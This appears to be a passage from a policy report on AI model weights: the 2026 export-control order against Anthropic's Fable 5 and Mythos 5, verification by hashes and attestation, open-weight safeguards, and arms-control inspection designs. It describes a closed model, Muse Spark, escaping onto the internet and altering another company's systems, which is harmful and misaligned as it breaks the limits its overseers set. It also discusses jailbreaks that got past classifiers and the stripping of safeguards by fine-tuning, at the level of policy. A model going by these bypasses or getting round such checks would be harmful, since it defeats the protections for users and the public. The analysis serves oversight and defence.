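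Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. the next day. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the letter's main demand, that Anthropic get a license before any export or transfer "of the Mythos or Fable models" to any destination abroad or to any foreign person anywhere. The requirement covered foreign employees at Anthropic's US offices. The letter was an "is informed" notice, which lets the Commerce Department impose a license requirement on one company immediately and without public comment.

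The order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It therefore disabled both products for everyone that night, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 first, on June 26, by exempting certain trusted partners and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's own foreign employees, from its license requirement. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the exemption did not mention Fable 5. For four days, the government therefore allowed Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, and blocked Fable 5. Both products ran the same weights, so the difference in treatment makes sense as a judgment about customers rather than about weights. A vetted company that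 defends critical infrastructure is less likely to misuse a model than an anonymous member of the public.

Commerce withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company had trained an improved classifier, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic did not report any change to the weights, so their hash was probably the same before and after the fix.

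### Two accounts of the bypass

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the administration's version in a post summarized in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). He wrote that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found the jailbreak, and that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused, and the administration issued the order reluctantly. Other officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking the company to cooperate.

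Anthropic said the government gave it 90 minutes to take the models down and no details of the threat. It called the jailbreak narrow and said the demonstration it reviewed had revealed only a few minor, known vulnerabilities. It distinguished this from a universal jailbreak, which would unblock a wide range of hacking abilities and which nobody had found in Fable 5. In later tests, Anthropic found that three less capable models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also write the exploit demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5.

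Anthropic had a great deal of money at stake when it tested the case against its own product, but it did get some outside support. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

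The government's case is harder to assess because Lutnick's letter did not explain the danger. In a letter titled *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026), four House members from both parties asked for the technical evaluations behind the order and whether models still on the market had the same abilities. Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China of using the jailbreak, but Semafor could not establish what evidence they had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this suspicion with the company.

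On the public evidence, Anthropic was probably right that this jailbreak exposed little. But officials had reason to worry about future jailbreaks, because Fable 5's weights could do everything Mythos 5's could, and a broad enough jailbreak would have given those abilities to any customer. Anthropic acknowledged in its launch announcement that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress toward a universal jailbreak in a brief test, and that preventing such jailbreaks completely was probably impossible.

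### What the order could have controlled

Export law applies to items, so the government needed an item that Anthropic was exporting. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out three possibilities: the weights, certain dangerous outputs, or any access to the running model.

The weights fit the law best, because they are information that a company can send abroad, much like a design for a machine. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* agrees that giving a foreigner access to the weights themselves would probably count as releasing technology. But Fable 5's customers never received the weights; they sent text to a server and got text back.

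A control on the weights would therefore have applied mainly to foreign employees who worked directly with the files. Anthropic could have kept both services running for customers everywhere. Rozenshtein warns that such a control might have backfired by locking out some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

Anthropic also sold Fable 5 through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If one of those companies ran the model in a foreign data center, somebody had sent the weights abroad, and a control on weights would have covered that copy. The control still would not have applied to a customer in Toronto who sent questions to a server in Virginia.

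Outputs do leave the servers, and an answer that helps build a cyberattack tool could arguably be an export. Some of these tools are controlled items, and the export rules define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. This interpretation fits the government's stated worry better than the others. But it would justify blocking only the dangerous answers, which Anthropic's classifiers were already meant to do. To justify a complete ban, Commerce would have had to show that the classifiers were inadequate. The letter also named the models rather than any type of output, and Mayer Brown notes that it did not identify the controlled items the models would help someone develop or use.

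Only a control on access explains why Anthropic had to disable the services, but such a control has the weakest legal basis. Under export law, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The Harvard essay examines whether a reply to a prompt releases the model in this sense. In a 2016 rule, Commerce explained that a release must reveal the technology, and that "theoretical or potential access" is not enough. Fable 5 customers do not see the weights, architecture or code. Companies also rely on advisory opinions that Commerce issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014 to treat remote use of cloud software as something other than an export.

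Commerce could reply that users can copy the model's abilities through distillation, so enough answers amount to a transfer. The Harvard essay compares distillation to reconstructing a program's source code, which programmers write, from its object code, which computers run but people can hardly read. A determined engineer can partly do this, yet the rules exclude object code from deemed exports. The essay argues that the possibility of distillation likewise should not make a chatbot's reply a release.

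The analogy is not exact, since companies can distill a model on a large scale. But because distillation does not transfer the weights themselves, it does little to justify reading the present law as covering every reply to a foreigner. It is a good reason for Congress to extend the law.

Anthropic had a possible defense in an exemption for software that is already widely distributed. Using it would have been awkward, because the company would have had to argue both that it had distributed Fable 5 widely and that customers never received it.

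The order was also much broader than one of its legal grounds, a rule on military-intelligence uses and users in particular countries, including China and Russia. The order applied to foreigners of every nationality. It did not rely on entry 4E091, the unenforced Biden-era control on weights. On June 23, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, leaving open whether the order was lawful. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick based the withdrawal on a new evaluation of the risk that the models would be diverted to the wrong users.

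### The Remote Access Security Act

The House passed the *Remote Access Security Act* on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22. The bill would give Commerce clear authority over remote access, which it defines as a foreign person's use of a controlled item through a network from somewhere other than the item's location. Commerce could restrict such access if it determined that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy.

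Supporters mainly wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips through the cloud. The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee and was still pending when Mayer Brown wrote about the order on June 30. The law firm sees the bill as a sign that legislators believed Commerce lacked this authority. The bill will lapse unless both houses pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

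The bill would make it much easier to treat the weights as the controlled item, because controls could apply even if a customer never received them. Officials would still have to decide which services to restrict. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 give customers access to the same weights, so a license requirement for access to those weights would cover both. To treat them differently, Commerce would have to judge how dangerous each service was in use, which would require examining the safeguards.

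### Why verified weights are not a verified system

Other parts of a deployed system also change what the same weights do. The table gives examples from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Most come from Anthropic's system card, and a reader listed the test scores in the Hacker News thread *System Card*.

| Part of the system | What it changed |
|---|---|
| Instructions | New standing instructions in the Claude app largely corrected poor responses to users who discussed suicide and self-harm |
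| Filters | Fable 5 performed like a weaker model on hacking tests, and Mythos 5 did not |
| Tools | On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, Mythos 5 scored 59.0 percent without tools and 64.5 percent with them |
| Routing | Opus 4.8, which has its own weights, answered the requests that Fable 5's filters flagged |
| Computing budget | On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, Mythos 5 scored 88.0 percent as a single agent and 93.3 percent as a team of agents |

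The team of agents cut the share of failed searches from 12.0 to 6.7 percent. But more computing does not always help. On Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated business, Fable 5 did best at the "high" effort setting, not "max", so a verifier who tested only at "max" would have missed its best performance.

Routing can also make an honest service fail a check. Suppose a customer asks Fable 5 a question about hacking and demands a proof that the declared weights produced the answer. Anthropic could not give a proof for Fable 5's weights, because Opus 4.8 wrote the reply. An outside test that compared writing styles might correctly report a substitution, but Anthropic had announced the substitution in advance. To interpret either result, the verifier needs to know the routing rule and have a reference for every model the service may use.

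A verifier could try to check the whole system. The classifiers have their own weights, which a server can hash, and an attestation could also cover the instructions and the routing software. With such an attestation, the inspector in the earlier example could have told the Fable 5 server from the Mythos 5 server immediately.

But these parts change far more often than a frontier model's weights. Anthropic altered one Fable 5 safeguard within two days of the launch and had a new cybersecurity classifier ready less than three weeks later. Anthropic can also adjust how cautious the classifiers are, and warns that they may change with experience. A regulator that insisted on approving every new hash would delay urgent repairs, while one that approved changes automatically would know that the system had changed but not whether it was still safe. The system also varies by customer, since many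 connect the model to tools on their own computers, which the provider's server cannot attest.

Even a perfect check of the whole system would not have prevented the dispute in June, because Amazon's researchers discovered a weakness in the Fable 5 service as Anthropic had released it. A system can match the approved one bit for bit and still become more dangerous when somebody learns how to get past its filters.

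Regulators therefore need to keep testing safeguards after they approve them, and developers need to report serious jailbreaks. Anthropic has promised to report them, and to give government testers early access to its safeguards as well as its models. These commitments are voluntary, and Anthropic has called for regulation that applies to all frontier developers.

### What someone with the weights could do

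Defenders of controls on weights can reasonably reply that a model's safeguards restrain only the people who reach it through the developer's service. Fable 5's classifiers are separate programs, so a thief with the weights could run the model without them. A copy taken from a Fable 5 server would be as dangerous as one taken from a Mythos 5 server. The thief could also fine-tune away many of the model's own refusals.

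Anthropic believes that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups that want to cause harm with chemical or biological weapons. When a government assesses theft of the weights, or a decision to send them abroad, it should judge them by what they can do without safeguards, regardless of the product's name.

In the Fable 5 case, a hash could therefore have confirmed to an official that Mythos 5's test results also described the model behind Fable 5's filters, though it could not have told the two products apart. According to *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026), CAISI has already examined what frontier models can do with their safeguards removed. If CAISI recorded the hash of the weights in each such test, it could apply the result to every product that used the same weights without repeating the test.

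Such a result would still be a minimum, because somebody who holds the weights can get more from the model than the testers did by adding better tools, spending more on computing or training it further. A tester who tried Mythos 5 only as a single agent on BrowseComp would have underestimated its score by more than five percentage points. Testers who want to know what a thief could do should use good tools and a large computing budget, and repeat the tests when better tools appear.

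The June order applied a law on technology transfer to people who only used a service. By Anthropic's count, hundreds of millions of people lost access because of a weakness that a new classifier largely fixed. Sacks says officials had asked for a fix and been refused. If true, this suggests they lacked a suitable way to require one. A power to order safeguard repairs by a deadline, with an independent test of the result, would have addressed the jailbreak directly. Export controls on weights would remain useful against the separate danger of a copy leaving the developer's control.

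## What can be checked or controlled once weights are public

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has its weights, the kind of file a thief would have to steal from the developer of a closed model. Publication makes some claims about weights easy for anyone to check and others impossible to check. It also puts the file outside export licensing and security duties. A government worried about a public model has to act on the developer before publication, or on the websites, cloud companies and chips that people need to use the model.

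### How publication changes the six claims

| Claim | What anyone can check after publication |
|---|---|
| Identity | Whether a file is an exact copy, by comparing hashes |
| Origin | Whether one public model came from another, but not what data or computing went into training |
| Properties | Anything that testing, fine-tuning or inspection can reveal, though hidden behavior may escape all three |
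| Custody | Nothing, because nobody can list the people who hold copies |
| Deployment | Whether a public service behaves like the published weights, but not what people run in private |
| Absence | Nothing, because nobody can rule out an altered copy somewhere |

According to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to detect and stop misuse, improve the safeguards on copies already in use, choose who has access, or withdraw the model.

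### Hashes and signed releases

Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, displays a SHA-256 hash for each large file. Users can check that a download matches the file on the site by comparing hashes, but an intruder who replaced the file would change the displayed hash too. Signatures address this problem, and in April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released the first full version of a tool for signing models. The tool hashes every file in a release, lists the hashes in one document, and signs it on the publisher's behalf.

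Suppose a hospital downloads a model whose publisher has signed a list of the files' hashes. If an intruder has altered one of the files, its hash won't match the one on the list. If the intruder has also altered the list, the signature check will fail. A valid signature shows who vouched for the files, but the publisher could still have signed a model that contains a backdoor.

Fine-tuned and quantized copies have new hashes, so the original signature does not cover them. Whoever makes a quantized copy can sign it and name the file it came from. If the conversion is deterministic, a verifier can repeat it and compare hashes. Fine-tuning is harder to repeat, because nondeterminism changes the result slightly and the person who did it may not share the data. Someone who removes a model's safeguards has no reason to sign the result.

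### Recognizing derived models

When the hash doesn't help, statistical tests can often show that two models share an ancestor. Sally Zhu and colleagues at Stanford published one such test in 2025. It relies on the fact that swapping two units in a layer, along with their weights, doesn't change the model's answers. If two models were trained from different random starting weights, unit 17 of one should resemble unit 17 of the other no more than it resembles unit 940. Fine-tuning leaves each unit in its place, so unit 17 of a fine-tuned model should still resemble unit 17 of the original.

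The tester measures how closely the two models match unit by unit, then shuffles one model's units and measures again. Two independent models would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching better in the original order than in all of 999 random shuffles. Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every pair that was not independent.

Someone can disguise a copied model by reordering its units, so the team built another version of the test that first matches units by how they respond to the same inputs. This version does not give an exact false-alarm rate, but in the experiments it reliably separated related models from unrelated ones, even after the team retrained individual layers from scratch.

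A tester who can only query a model has to accept more errors. In 2025, Ivica Nikolić, Teodora Baluta and Prateek Saxena tested a query-only method for identifying derived models on more than 600 models with up to four billion weights. The method found 80 to 90 percent of the derived models, and 90 to 95 percent of the models it flagged were derived.

The share of flags that are correct would be much lower on a site where few models derive from the one a regulator is looking for. Suppose a test finds 85 percent of derivatives and wrongly flags 5 percent of other models. If half the models are derivatives, 94 percent of its flags are correct. If only 100 of 10,000 models are derivatives, it flags 85 of them and 495 others, so only 15 percent of its flags are correct. The site has the weights of every model it hosts, so it could run the more exact test on the 580 flagged models.

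A similarity score between two models' weights means little unless we know how often unrelated models score as high. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI accused Huawei of building a model from one of Alibaba's Qwen models, citing a correlation of 0.927 between statistics of their weights. Huawei denied it, and an outsider would need that rate to judge the accusation.

Distillation defeats tests of the weights altogether, because the student can start from its own random weights.

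### Safeguards that survive further training

Someone who downloads a model, like someone who steals one, can run it without the developer's filters, which leaves only the safeguards inside the weights. According to *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026), removing those safeguards sometimes takes only minutes.

In 2024 several teams tried to build safeguards that would survive fine-tuning. Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues simulated an attacker's fine-tuning while training a model and adjusted the weights so that the safeguards would remain. They reported that the safeguards withstood hundreds of further training steps. Later that year, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues re-examined this method and a related one and found that small changes to the test conditions could defeat both.

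*Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues, instead kept dangerous knowledge out of the training data. The team removed biology documents that could help someone make a weapon, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the computing needed for training and did not measurably reduce the models' other abilities. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, more than ten times as much as earlier methods could withstand.

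The longest of these attacks took about 1.2 × 10^19 operations by the 6 × N × D formula. One H100 chip running at 40 percent of its top speed could do that in about nine hours. The experiment is therefore good evidence of resistance to casual tampering but weak evidence of resistance to a well-funded group, which could train for much longer if it found enough suitable text.

Filtering also did not stop a model from using dangerous information in the prompt, so a filtered model with a search tool could look up some of what was left out of its training. The method suits biology better than hacking. A developer can leave out documents on dangerous viruses and still have a useful model, but much of what a hacker needs to know is ordinary programming.

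OpenAI assumed that people would remove the safeguards from gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. Before the release, its researchers fine-tuned the larger model to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking tasks. The fine-tuned model still performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. It was at most slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models.

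Comparing a new model with those already public is the right kind of test for a model that its developer cannot recall, but each release can look like a small step while total capability keeps rising. In their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, UK AISI and CAISI used ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks on the software inside the Chrome browser. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, scored 24 percent, and Kimi K3, released a month later, scored 32 percent.

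The leading open-weight models of 2026 have offered little resistance to misuse for hacking, even with their weights unaltered. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of UK AISI's tasks, but a few repeated attempts got past the refusal. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, a later Z.ai model, between 64 and 100 percent of the time, but did not work on Claude models with their safeguards on. The paper was published for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but government tests of other open models also found weak safeguards. In biology, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive questions than American models did.

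### How far open-weight models lag behind

Evaluators usually measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding a closed model that performs about as well as the best open one and counting the months between their releases. In July 2026, UK AISI estimated that leading open-weight models trailed by four to seven months in cyber ability. The gap had been six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

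The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The higher figure comes from longer simulated attacks, in which GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. The main simulation has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI considers the simulations weaker evidence because there are few of them and they have no active defenders. UK AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it may have slightly overestimated the lag.

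Newer estimates are similar. Lee and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in October 2026, using an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI. Their tests differ from UK AISI's, so the higher number does not show that the gap has grown. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 8, 2026) concludes that the gap has "broadly held". Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, about five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5, and the two models performed about equally on three new simulations, though neither completed the hardest one.

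Estimates for other abilities, several of them collected on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, cover a similar range.

| Published | Ability measured | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General ability (Epoch AI) | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | General ability (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| July 2026 | Cyber (UK AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Assembling furniture from photos (Epoch AI) | About 7 months |
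| October 2026 | Cyber (Lee and Barry) | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Cyber (UK AISI) | Broadly unchanged since July |

### What the lag means for controls on closed weights

If a free equivalent appears six months after a model's release, a thief who steals the model on release day gains about six months over people who wait, and one who steals it four months later gains about two. Strong security therefore matters most while a model is new, including before its release, a period these estimates leave out.

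Export controls on a closed model similarly keep its abilities from foreigners only until an open model matches them. In July 2026, shortly after the government withdrew its order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, no open model came close to the best closed ones at writing attacks. On ExploitBench, the best closed models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 cases on average, while the open model Kimi K3 did so in none. By November, foreigners could download a model that matched Mythos 5 in UK AISI's simulations. Had the order stayed in force, it would have denied them that level of ability for about five months.

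Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, argues that the order was hard to sustain while comparable abilities were available elsewhere. Weaker models could also find the minor vulnerabilities in the Amazon report, but the ExploitBench results show that the strongest hacking abilities were not yet available elsewhere.

The European Code of Practice in effect allows for the lag between leading models and open-weight ones, since its security duty ends when a better open-weight model appears. By Epoch AI's general measure, that would typically happen about four months after a leading model is released.

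A lag of a few months can be valuable if defenders use it. According to Fasano and colleagues, organizations with early access to Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had a similar model. But users are not protected from a flaw until they install the fix. In a test that Epoch AI published in October, GLM-5.3 used public fixes that had not yet reached Firefox users to build working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. Both a longer lag and faster updates would help defenders.

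### Where a government can still act

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), Khawam argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of the weights, but only at the right chokepoints. The weight file is a poor chokepoint. The former U.S. export control entry 4E091 did not cover published weights, and WilmerHale noted in *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) that a model's license terms could decide whether it counted as published. Other possible chokepoints also have gaps.

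| Where a government could act | What officials could check | What would get past them |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, before publication | How dangerous the weights are after fine-tuning | Models from other countries |
| Websites that host weights | Exact copies by hash, altered ones by statistical tests | Foreign sites and private sharing |
| Companies that sell access to models | Which models they offer | Customers who run a model themselves |
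| Makers and owners of chips | How many chips a data center has | Models that need only a few chips |

The government can restrict chip sales without knowing which model a customer will run. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) describes the November rule on sales to foreign data centers. The rule should make it harder to serve the largest open models to many users, but Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within about a year.

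MacCarthy thinks governments can enforce a ban on dangerous open models through the companies that distribute or host them. Most users download weights from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and all of these companies are subject to US law. MacCarthy answers the objection that only outlaws would then have the models by pointing out that governments ban guns and pirated films even though some people still obtain them. A ban would make a dangerous model unattractive to ordinary companies and force anyone else who used it to do so secretly.

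The comparison with piracy works better for some harms than for others. A law that cuts piracy by 90 percent is a success, but if ten capable groups still had a model that can help make a biological weapon, that might be too many. MacCarthy accepts that foreign data centers and companies are the main difficulty and calls for cooperation with China.

Cloud companies would also have trouble enforcing a ban on a model. They can remove it from their own catalogues, but a customer can upload altered weights with a new hash. The cloud company cannot see what those weights are if the customer runs them in a trusted execution environment, the same technology that protects a developer's weights from a data center's owner.

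In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask what a ban on open weights would look like and whether a government could implement it. That depends mostly on what the ban prohibits. Officials can easily see whether an American company has published weights. They can check large hosting sites with hashes and statistical tests, though with some false alarms. They have almost no way to enforce a ban on possessing weights.

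The US government had not banned Chinese open-weight models by October 2026. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that it was relying on technical defenses against distillation, limits on government purchases, and support for American competitors. According to an essay in the legal magazine Lawfare, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had called sanctions "on the table". Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes export controls, arguing that they fail and do serious unintended damage. It proposes relying instead on the companies that provide access to models, which is close to MacCarthy's view of who can enforce a rule.

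### The US review of frontier models

In August 2026 the Trump administration began a voluntary review of new frontier models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that open-weight models from American companies are exempt. The White House had no plans to publish the review framework, so outsiders know about the exemption only from press reports. MacCarthy attributes the exemption partly to lobbying by NVIDIA and a new trade group.

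MacCarthy objects that a model's danger does not depend on how its developer sells it. During a security test, a contractor's mistake let Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 onto the internet, where it altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, so the reported exemption would spare it a review that a closed model would face.

Reviewers should remove an open model's safeguards themselves, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and judge what remains. Supporters of the exemption can argue that a review is pointless if anyone can remove the safeguards afterwards, and this approach answers them better than MacCarthy's reply that people can also strip safety features from closed models through distillation or fine-tuning services. Such a review would matter more for an open model than for a closed one, because a developer can repair or withdraw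 a closed model if the reviewers have missed something.

### Licensing and free speech

A law requiring permission to publish weights would raise the question of whether weights are speech. In the 1990s, the State Department refused to let Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, share an encryption program's source code or a paper describing it. Bernstein sued, and a federal district court held that the First Amendment protected both as speech. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, but the court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case and the government relaxed its rules, so the appeal set no lasting precedent.

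An essay in Lawfare uses this case to argue that there is no general right to distribute weights. Programmers read source code and use it to explain ideas to one another, but nobody can read a trillion unlabeled numbers that way. Another Lawfare essay argues the opposite. That position has some force because scientists do publish weights for others to study, but a person who uploads a model mainly so that others can run it is distributing a tool.

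Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections. Courts have long required such protections when officials license films or other expression before release. Under these protections, officials must decide quickly, a court must be able to review a refusal promptly, and the government must justify the refusal.

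Deadlines like these would suit open weights well, because a mistaken approval may be permanent, whereas a mistaken delay sets a developer back a few weeks. The voluntary American review allows 30 days, according to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026), so a short deadline need not rule out serious testing. The government might find it harder to justify a refusal in open court, particularly if its evidence was a secret method of attack.

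### China's choice and other countries' dependence

American licensing would have limited effect as long as Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Beijing could stop these releases and has not, so officials evidently did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. Open releases have brought Chinese companies attention, talent and investment. They have also put Chinese technology into products around the world and undercut the prices of American competitors.

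Webster doubts that fear of domestic dissent will change this policy, because the state already watches the platforms dissidents would need to reach a large audience. Webster finds cyberattacks on Chinese interests a more plausible trigger. Xi Jinping's July 2026 speech endorsed open source but also called for "security and controllability", and Webster concluded that Beijing had not decided how to balance the two.

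The October draft of China's export controls is consistent with that conclusion. It exempts what is already public, but officials who can quickly approve a new open-source release can also refuse it, so the draft would give Beijing an easy way to change its policy on open releases. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, treats the draft as a possible shift away from China's long support for openness and considers what that would mean for AI sovereignty, a country's ability to run AI without depending on foreign suppliers.

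*Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, an essay by a co-author of a CNAS index, counts 50 government-backed language model projects outside the United States and China. Of the 40 that disclose how they built their models, 23 used an existing open-weight model for at least some of the work. If Beijing ended open releases, these governments would keep the weights they had already downloaded. Their models would fall further behind each month, but nobody could switch them off the way Fable 5 was switched off for its customers in June.

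Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the June order led foreign customers to distrust American services and pushed them toward Chinese models. They note that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised its freedom from borders. Z.ai could not have trained the model overnight, so the order could have influenced only the release's timing and marketing. They also cite OpenRouter, a company that routes requests to many models, where Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. That growth began long before the order, and OpenRouter's figures exclude customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

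### The case for open weights

More than 200 companies signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against restrictions on open weights. They argue that open weights let small companies and universities build on advanced models, force sellers to compete, and let customers keep their data and adapt a model to their own needs. Many signatories profit from openness. NVIDIA, for example, sells the chips that open models run on, and Amazon and Microsoft rent out servers to run them.

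There is still good evidence for lower prices. UK AISI estimated that one of its long simulated attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far. Customers who run a model themselves also gain stability, because no provider can change or withdraw it.

The signatories also claim that openness improves safety because outsiders can inspect the weights. Research on verification supports this claim. Most experiments on proofs of inference, replay and hidden behavior used Llama or Qwen models, and few outside researchers could have done that work on closed weights.

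The letter compares open weights with open-source software but leaves out that some users of a public model won't want its dangers fixed. When researchers find a bug in open-source software, its users install a repair because they want to be safe. But people who want to make a weapon will keep the old version of a model that researchers have found can help them. Inspection can warn society about a dangerous ability but cannot remove it from copies that people already have. The signatories admit that altered versions are "difficult to trace or reverse", but they reject a ban because defenders need models as capable as those of attackers.

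The argument that open weights help defenders also has some support. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, believes a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, replies that attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot. Defenders can also get capable closed models through programs like Project Glasswing, but only if a developer admits them.

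Other supporters of openness point to China. Just Security published an argument that ending American open-weight development would probably not slow Chinese progress and would turn the rest of the world toward Chinese models. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) accepts that a published model has no "kill switch" but wants the government to promise tens of billions of dollars for safe and capable American open-weight models. New safeguards could then spread to other countries along with the models.

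This is a good argument for publishing a model about as capable as the best one already public, since a dangerous user gains little from it. It does not justify publishing a model six months ahead. An American laboratory could close that whole gap in a day by publishing its best weights, which would give attackers abilities that defenders had expected to have more time to prepare for.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) rejects a choice between only open and closed models. Moonshot's practice suggests one compromise, in which a developer offers a model as a service before publishing its weights. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a service on July 16, 2026, and scheduled the weights for July 27. UK AISI and CAISI published their test results on July 23, four days before the planned release, when Moonshot could still have decided to withhold the weights. Moonshot left a similar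 interval for Kimi K3.1 Pro, launching the service in October and publishing the weights in November.

A law could require an inspection period before developers publish the weights of their most capable models. Inspectors would record a hash of the weights, then fine-tune the model on the developer's servers to see what it could do without safeguards. When the weights were published, anyone could use the hash to check whether the developer had released the same file that the inspectors received before fine-tuning.

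## Designs for checking weights between states

A government can order a developer in its own country to submit to an inspection, but not a rival government. Vice President JD Vance said in an interview, quoted in AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, that he did not know whether the United States would pause frontier AI if the risks became intolerable, because China might carry on. Several research groups have designed checks that could settle such doubts. Nobody has tried any of them between governments, so support for them comes from engineering arguments, a few small pilots and the history of nuclear arms control.

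### What the main design assumes

The most detailed design comes from Baker and colleagues, who drew on published research and 18 interviews with experts. They assume that two states have agreed to follow a rule, such as testing every frontier model for dangerous abilities before wide release, and to let each other check compliance. They also assume that a cheating state could make its chip designers, cloud companies and AI developers all help. Ordinary computer security rarely faces this problem, because defenders can usually trust at least one of these groups. The design covers only large-scale computing and does not address how to punish violations.

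The verifier has to establish four claims:

1. The declared computing jobs happened as declared.
2. The models, data and code in those jobs comply with the rule.
3. The known data centers did no other large jobs.
4. The state has no hidden data centers large enough to matter.

If all four are true, the state cannot have broken the rule on a large scale. But a state that cheats has to get past only one check and will choose the weakest. A verifier who would catch 99 percent of false declarations but only 30 percent of hidden data centers should expect a cheating state to hide a data center, and has a 30 percent chance of finding it.

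### The six layers

Baker and colleagues propose six layers, each of which could in principle support all four claims without the others.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of the weights, data and code they use | The suspected state owns the chips and may have made them |
| Network taps | Separate devices copy a random sample of the data passing between chips | The best taps need redesigned hardware, and encrypted data is unreadable without the key |
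| Analog sensors | Meters show how hard the chips are working, and trusted machines rerun some of the work | Measurements are imprecise |
| Whistleblower programs | Employees meet the verifier regularly and can report violations safely | A small, loyal team may keep quiet |
| Staff interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent answers | People can lie successfully |
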